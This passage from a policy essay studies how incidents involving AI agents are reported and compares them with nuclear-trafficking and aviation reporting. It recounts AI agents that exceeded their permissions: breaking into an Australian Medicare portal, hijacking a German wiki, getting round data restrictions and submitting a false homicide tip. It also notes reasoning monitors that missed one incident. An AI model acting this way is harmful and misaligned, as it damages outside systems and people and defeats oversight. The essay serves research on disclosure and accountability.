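To test this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual outputs from the run, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

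Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks, even though it had the full transcripts and the models, and the owners of the hacked systems had neither. Software may not sort such events reliably either. Anthropic tested new monitoring tools that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

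### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

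OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The email said that a model had run instructions on the server, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

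The company emailed this to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it in a daily check about 36 hours later, began to verify the flaw on 14 September and confirmed it the next day. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

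Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

OpenAI apologised four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted on 6 October that it had botched its handling of the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian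 lawmakers that day.

OpenAI wrote its email as a vulnerability report, which may have added to the delay. Such a report normally warns of a weakness that somebody might exploit, so the agency's staff first checked whether the weakness was real. But OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one. An email with the subject line "our AI agent broke into your server in June" would probably have reached senior officials sooner.

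### The false tip and the German wiki

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gave the police's account before Anthropic released its report. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay "unacceptable" and stressed that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

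Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and several others. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses and because the organisations had asked it to, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

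The false tip is even harder to classify than the break-ins. Anyone may use a public tip form, so no barrier failed, but the same tip from a prankster would have been deliberate misuse.

OpenAI was less open about another case, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, wrote Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting cyberattacks by "escaped AI agents", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). It also called such events "misalignments", so it used the language of both attacks and accidents.

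### Where the time went

The table covers the cases for which the main dates are public.

| Case | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told the owner | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's first three incidents** | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| **Anthropic's fourth incident** | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September, by Anthropic |
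| **Medicare portal** | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| **Philadelphia police site** | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | By 9 October, by the police |

In the Medicare case and Anthropic's fourth incident, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything, and no choice of reporting channel would have shortened that part. Once they had noticed, Anthropic began contacting the owners three days after finding its first three incidents, while OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and then send a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Requiring developers to determine the cause before reporting would encourage similar delays.

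### The Medicare breach under three sorting rules

A government that required public reports of AI accidents and confidential reports of AI security incidents could sort events by intent, by consequence or by who was harmed. The table applies each rule to the Medicare breach. The last column assumes that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion on its own before hearing from OpenAI.

| Sorting rule | Question | Channel for OpenAI's report | Channel for Services Australia's report |
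|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Did a person mean to break in? | Public, because nobody had asked for a break-in | Restricted at first, because it would look like an attack |
| **Consequence** | Did the event harm people, or could it have done so? | Public if near misses count; otherwise restricted | The same, once the agency knows what the intruder reached |
| **Who was harmed** | Did the AI system harm an outsider, or did an outsider harm the reporter's own system? | Public, because OpenAI's agent harmed an outsider | Restricted, because an outsider broke into its portal |

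Sorting by intent follows the nuclear definition of security, which was written for human thieves and saboteurs. An AI agent that spends hours looking for a way into a server also seems to be acting deliberately in some sense. A rule that counted the agent's own aims as intent would depend on the kind of evidence that Anthropic misread in July. Counting only what people intended is simpler, but the developer must then take the time to rule out that a person was steering the agent, for example with instructions planted on a web page.

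The consequence rule has the advantage of making the difference between accident and attack irrelevant. The OECD's AI monitor already works this way. *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (OECD, 2026) describes an attack on a tool that OpenAI used to build its apps, which exposed no user data. The monitor's automated explanation is based on whether harm had occurred or was plausible, regardless of who was behind the attack.

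The Medicare breach did little harm that is known, but a criminal could have used the same flaw to run instructions on a government server. Under a rule that sorts incidents by their consequences, whether the breach goes to the public channel depends on how the law treats near misses. The rule would also send the worst attacks to the public channel, which is the opposite of what supporters of separate channels want.

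Sorting incidents by who was harmed follows the distinction Pustozerova and colleagues draw between safety and security. They point out that ordinary cybersecurity reporting assumes a malicious actor and a harmed system operator. Services Australia fits the role of harmed operator. OpenAI doesn't fit the role of malicious actor because it had no malicious aim, but its agent did what a malicious actor would do.

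Under each of the three rules, OpenAI's report can go to the public channel whether or not the owner has repaired the flaw. The portal still had the flaw when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, so anyone could have learned how to get in from a full public report that day.

### What a report on an AI agent needs to contain

Investigators can tell an accident from an attack only if somebody kept the right records. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report on a compromised agent should include. The items on the resulting list fall into three groups.

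1. **What the agent did, step by step.** This means its messages, its written reasoning, everything it read or changed, and where outside data came from. The report should also give the degree of independence that the designers allowed and the degree that the agent actually had at the time.
2. **What it was able to do.** The report should list the tools available to the agent, those it used and the results, its actions on the underlying computer, the identity and permissions it used, and who or what gave it the task.
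3. **How its parts worked together.** An agent may call on other agents. The report needs the planned arrangement, the arrangement that actually ran, and the messages between the parts.

Several of these items can help tell an accident from an attack. If the agent acted after reading a web page with hidden instructions, the record of outside data should show them. If a malicious employee gave the order, the chain of delegation leads back to him. But if every part worked as designed and the problem came from how the parts interacted, the records may show no attacker and no single fault.

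The list is based on expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that investigators could use it to classify real incidents. It was drawn up for attacks on agents, although Pustozerova and colleagues think the description of the agent could also be used for accidents. That is an argument for a common form, because a developer could fill in the same fields before knowing what had happened.

Logs may be deleted before anyone discovers an attack. European law requires operators of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and the company found it in August, so a developer that deleted its records after six months might never have known. An attacker who knows what reports must contain may also design an attack that leaves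 no trace in them, or get a compromised agent to alter its own logs. Investigators who find no sign of an attack therefore have only weak evidence that the incident was an accident.

Such detailed records would be dangerous to publish because they can include passwords, personal data and trade secrets. Somebody might attack a company to force it to reveal them in its report. Pustozerova and colleagues separate what a company should record from what it should disclose, and suggest different levels of detail for public release, reproducing the incident and court cases.

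They do not work out the levels field by field, but the Medicare breach shows how the idea might work. The public would learn that an AI agent got into a government statistics portal without permission, when it did so, and what kind of data it reached. Engineers trying to reproduce the breach would get the exact instructions the agent sent to the server. A court would need the original logs, stored so that nobody could change them unnoticed, and evidence of who had authorised the task.

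Pustozerova and colleagues would replace the narrative in standard reports with broad categories, each containing enough incidents that nobody could identify a particular company. This protects privacy well when there are thousands of reports, but with only a handful of known break-ins by AI agents, the categories would have to be so broad that readers would learn almost nothing. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could build on its analysis, which they could not do with only a list of categories.

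### Whether European law covers the tests

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as early as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute is partly about whether a test meant to be sealed off becomes a real-world test when the agent gets out.

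The companies can argue that they never planned a real-world trial and that an accident does not turn laboratory work into one. The Commission could answer that the exclusion makes sense only for work that stays in the laboratory. The companies' argument is weaker for models already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released about nine months before the model sent the false tip. European regulators have little reason to care about a police website in Philadelphia, but the German wiki is a more obvious case for them.

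If the lawyers are right, whether an event is reportable would in effect depend on the model's stage of development. A break-in by a customer's agent could be reportable, while an identical break-in by an unreleased model would not be, even if it did the same damage to the server's owner. Yet developers often test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

### Reporting before anyone settles the cause

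A developer can avoid having to classify an incident as an accident or an attack by reporting it through both the safety and security channels. The developer sends a restricted report with the technical details and publishes a short notice without them. Anthropic did something similar in July. It contacted the owners, gave PyPI's staff the technical signs of the attack, and published an account without the victims' names three days after the first notifications.

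Filing twice creates some extra work, and a single break-in may produce public notices from both the developer and the victim. A shared reference number would stop people from counting the break-in twice. The victim also needs a say in the timing of the developer's announcement. The documents tabled in Canberra show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A victim can reasonably ask for a few days' notice while staff repair a server, but should not be able to block the announcement indefinitely.

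Another option is to send every report to one channel by default and transfer it later if it belongs in the other. The default would have to be the restricted channel, because nobody can withdraw a published attack method. But a report could then stay there indefinitely. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German wiki until journalists found out, and a confidential report to a government office might not have changed that. A transfer rule therefore needs a deadline and somebody other than the developer to enforce it. It also needs an exception for events that put people in danger, as at Hueypoxtla, where the authorities could not wait to learn the robbers' motive.

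An "undetermined" class would let people report an incident without guessing at facts they lack. The ITDB has such a group for incidents whose connection with trafficking is unknown. The class would have suited Hugging Face in the first days, when the company could see an intrusion but may not have known who was behind it. It would have been less useful to OpenAI in September, because by then the company knew broadly what its agent had done in Australia, and the facts fitted both categories.

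Unlike the ITDB's group, an "undetermined" class would also need its own access rule. If the class were confidential, a company could avoid publicity by leaving an embarrassing accident "undetermined" for years. The label is safer as a field in the record, with a review date and no effect on who may read the record. A further label for unauthorised action by an AI system without a human attacker would allow cases like the Medicare breach to be counted separately from accidents and attacks.

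These remedies work best together. The developer would send the restricted report and warn the owner as soon as it found the break-in, marking the cause "undetermined" if necessary. It would publish the short notice by a fixed date, whatever the investigation concluded. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August to repair its server, before anyone settled whether to call the breach an accident or an attack.

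## Whether confidentiality brings in more reports

Letting a developer mark the cause of a break-in "undetermined" removes one reason for delay, but the developer still has to choose to report, or be made to. Supporters of restricted channels say that companies and governments report more when outsiders cannot read what they send. Testing this properly would require knowing how many events happened and how many were reported, both with and without secrecy. Nobody knows how many incidents with radioactive material happen, so the nuclear evidence is indirect. Aviation has better evidence, but most of it is about hiding the reporter's name rather than the event.

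### How many states use the ITDB

The share of participating states that report to the ITDB has fallen despite its promise of confidentiality. The IAEA received reports from 49 of 138 participating states (36%) in 2018 and from 34 of 145 (23%) in 2025, according to figures in Nuclear News.

Some states that report nothing may be unable to tell whether they have had an incident. A government that keeps no reliable register of its radioactive sources won't notice when one goes missing.

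There is some direct evidence that confidentiality brings in more reports. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, some states give information to the IAEA's ITDB only on the understanding that it will stay confidential. The IAEA would therefore probably receive fewer reports if it published every record. The centre does not name these states or estimate how many incidents they report.

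The annual number of incidents is weak evidence of whether states are becoming more willing to report. For example, late reports account for the rise from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. The annual figure seems to count incidents by when they were reported rather than when they happened, because the IAEA's running total was 4,390 at the end of 2024, and adding 236 gives exactly the 4,626 in the next factsheet.

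The IAEA also traced a 2006 spike in reports to one country's new reporting practice. Reports of stray material had risen between 2003 and 2005, when more radiation detectors came into use at borders and scrapyards. More reports can result from better detection, better record-keeping or more thefts.

### A public count to compare

The James Martin Center (CNS) compiled its public database for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Its researchers searched official notices and news reports from around the world and found 352 incidents for 2020 and 2021. The ITDB recorded 231 for the same two years, according to Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*.

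A few researchers reading public sources found 50% more incidents than governments had reported in private. This seems to count against confidentiality, though the result depends heavily on the years compared. The figures below come from Meyer; the IAEA; Meyer, Cotton and colleagues (2019), in *CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*; and Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

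| Year | ITDB | CNS database |
|---|---|---|
| **2018** | 253 | 156 |
| **2019** | 189 | 167 |
| **2020** | 111 | 183 |
| **2021** | 120 | 169 |
| **Total** | 673 | 675 |

The totals over the four years are almost identical. The pandemic delayed some official reporting, which may explain part of the ITDB's low figures for 2020 and 2021.

The two databases may contain different incidents despite their similar totals. The IAEA records an incident only if the state concerned reports or confirms it, even if newspapers have already covered it. CNS needed a published source, so it would have missed a seizure that the police kept quiet. The ITDB also includes scams with harmless material, which don't fit the CNS definition because no radioactive material is out of control.

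Only Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States routinely publish their incidents, and they accounted for 83% of the CNS database's total in 2019. Meyer, Lengacher and Oh, in *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, attribute their large share to compulsory public reporting, not to poor security.

In 2021 CNS recorded 150 incidents in the United States, more than the 120 the ITDB recorded worldwide. American companies report losses and thefts because the law requires it, even though most of the notices become public. Some companies may still hide incidents, but publicity has not stopped others from reporting. The comparison also suggests that the United States had not reported all its incidents to the ITDB by then, despite the promise of confidentiality.

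### Evidence of undercounting

Russian government documents suggest that both databases miss many incidents. They report 209 incidents involving loss of control over radiation sources in 2018 and 192 in 2019, more than CNS found worldwide in each of those years. CNS had only 50 Russian incidents for 2013 to 2021, all from media reports.

The Russian totals cover more than the CNS database does, including people who set off radiation alarms at border crossings. The documents give no details of individual incidents, so researchers could not remove the ones that didn't fit. Meyer still concludes that such incidents reach the Russian government about as often as they reach the American one.

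Russia takes part in the ITDB, but outsiders cannot see what it reports there. It cannot have reported all 192 of its 2019 incidents, because the ITDB received only 189 from all countries that year. Some of the 192 were probably outside the ITDB's scope. Still, the gap shows that a government can collect many reports at home without sharing them abroad, even in confidence.

American data has gaps too. Department of Energy employees lost plutonium and caesium sources while travelling, and the public learned of the loss only through investigative journalism in 2018. The sources were not civilian, so the loss did not go through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public reporting system.

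Neither database can include an incident that nobody noticed. Leonid Smirnov's employer never noticed that the uranium he took home from Podolsk was missing, so no reporting rule would have revealed the theft before his arrest.

Researchers could estimate some of what is missing by matching the two databases. Suppose one contains 120 incidents, the other 169, and 60 appear in both. The larger database then includes half of the incidents in the smaller one. If it also includes half of all incidents, the true total is about 338. This method works only if appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That is doubtful, because American incidents can easily reach both. Outsiders cannot do the matching because they cannot read the ITDB's records.

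CNS stopped updating its database on 22 February 2023, so there is no matching public count for the ITDB's 236 reports in 2025.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

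The American aviation regulator, the FAA, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Eisenbraun (1980) wrote in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that it ran for about a year "without result". Many in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself.

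In April 1976 NASA, the American space agency, took over receiving the reports. NASA also does aviation research but does not regulate airlines. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which handles reports as follows.

1. **Sending the report.** A pilot, air traffic controller or anyone else describes a mistake or hazard to NASA. Many reports arrive through an airline's own reporting programme.
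2. **Checking for accidents and crimes.** NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.
3. **Removing the name.** An aviation specialist deletes everything that could identify the reporter. If the hazard needs attention, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it.
4. **Publishing the event.** NASA puts selected reports, without names, in a database that anyone can search.

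The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. It says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management (FAA). Reporters can also avoid a penalty for breaking a rule, but according to NASA, only if the violation was inadvertent and they have not been found guilty of another in the previous five years.

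The switch from the FAA to NASA is the closest thing to an experiment on who should receive reports. The same people could report the same kinds of mistake, and far more of them did so once reports no longer went to the regulator. But the FAA also persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the programme to their members, and agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the data.

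The original protection from punishment was so broad that one report could protect everybody involved in an incident, and the FAA thought this prevented it from enforcing its rules. Its head tried to end the immunity in 1979 but, after strong opposition, settled for a conditional waiver. This has not kept people from reporting. Reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year in the system's earlier decades, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. In 2026 they generally exceeded 10,000 a month, although there were only 8,846 in February.

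### What the aviation numbers can show

The growth in reports overstates the effect of sending them to NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, estimates that the ASRS will receive about 126,000 reports a year and that airlines will forward 107,100 (85%) of them. The people who wrote those forwarded reports have already told an airline. NASA's independence may make them more willing to let the airline pass a report on, but it cannot be the only reason they wrote it.

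NASA warns that voluntary reports have biases that nobody can fully measure. Near collisions may seem more common in one area because pilots there know about the ASRS and like to use it. The number of reports of a particular kind of event is only the minimum number of times it happened. A rise in reports therefore cannot by itself show that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more honest.

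Unlike the ITDB, the ASRS conceals who reported an event but not the event itself. Somebody who reports a hijacking or a bomb threat to NASA gets no confidentiality. The ASRS is therefore good evidence for protecting people who admit mistakes, but not for keeping attacks secret.

A regulator can get nearly complete reporting when people have little to fear from it. Pilots, for example, are rarely to blame for hitting a bird, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported through the FAA's own systems, according to Wei and Heim.

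### When outsiders checked the regulator's count

Even when people report, the recipient may not count the reports. After most American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and lost their jobs, the FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a consumer group, doubted this and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original field reports.

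Moore (1987) reports in *Aviation Safety* that the group looked at three of the FAA's nine regions and found many reports that had never reached the database. After investigating, the FAA raised its count of near collisions from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Near collisions had been increasing since the strike. From 1985 the FAA recorded reports as soon as they arrived, instead of waiting for an inspector to investigate.

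Moore does not say that the FAA left reports out on purpose, and the old procedure would explain many of the gaps. But the omissions supported the FAA's claim that the system was safe, and the agency corrected them only after outsiders read the raw reports. California and New York have exempted AI developers' incident reports from their public records laws, so a consumer group could not use those laws to make the same check. If secrecy brings in more reports, that benefit has to be weighed against the loss of outside checks on what officials do with the reports.

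### The same design on the railways

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the ASRS for trains, again with NASA receiving the reports. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some left because they thought the system was ineffective. NASA expected only about 4,000 railway reports a year.

Railway workers get much the same protection as pilots, but only if their company has signed an agreement with the regulator. An individual pilot can decide to report to the ASRS, whereas a railway company can prevent its drivers from taking part by not signing. SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incidents, would have a similar weakness.

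Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and their staff have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme. Wei and Heim also warn that a regulator that works as closely with industry as the FAA does might come to serve the companies' interests.

### Legal duties, voluntary channels and near misses

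In the nine American industries that Wei and Heim studied, governments generally make companies report serious harm and use voluntary channels for much of the rest. Mandatory reporting can produce many reports without a promise of confidentiality. One analysis they cite found that about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database came from device manufacturers that were legally required to submit them.

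Companies look for ways around vague rules, however, so the wording of a reporting duty affects what they report, whatever the rules on confidentiality. Some American states required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key and could read the data. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

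Rules that require reports only of serious harm miss most of what could help prevent the next accident. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim find general agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses, which often stay hidden unless somebody volunteers them. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a court case. The survey did not measure whether they actually reported more. It also concerned legal protection, which a government can give while still making the lessons public.

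Some people worry about being identified even when a system is anonymous, and anonymity makes it harder for investigators to ask further questions. Wei and Heim also point out that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, since people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, and they suggest that separate systems may be necessary. That would divide reports by purpose, so an accident and an attack could go through the same voluntary channel. But their study leaves out attacks on AI systems, so it does not settle whether security reports need more secrecy.

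### What would settle the question for AI

California's first annual summary, due in January 2027, may include a count of reports, while the EU's AI Office need not publish one. But a count alone would not show whether confidentiality brings in more reports. If California announced two incidents, readers could not tell whether developers had reported every incident or withheld another 20.

The most useful missing figure is the number of incidents that developers should have reported. This number may be easier to estimate for AI than for radioactive material, because developers can search their records for events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found its first three break-ins this way. Independent auditors could search a sample of records from several developers, then check how many of the incidents each developer had reported. They would still miss events that left no trace in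 the records.

Auditors would also need to compare reporting under different secrecy rules. They will soon have a chance to do this in California and New York, which define an incident in almost the same way and will require reports from many of the same developers. If New York's office later requires more publication and California does not, researchers could see whether those developers start to tell New York less. Some differences would have other causes, such as New York's shorter deadline and its fines.

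For a fair comparison, both offices would need to publish the date of each incident as well as the date of the report. Otherwise a batch of reports about old incidents could look like a sudden improvement in reporting, as it could in the ITDB's figures for 2025. The offices should also say whether each report came from the company or from somebody else. Developers might report the same number of incidents under both rules but leave more out of the reports that will become public, so researchers would need to compare the details too.

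The main obstacle is that very few events will meet either state's definition. If developers report three incidents in one year and one in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. Near misses would give researchers many more cases, but neither state requires developers to report most of them.
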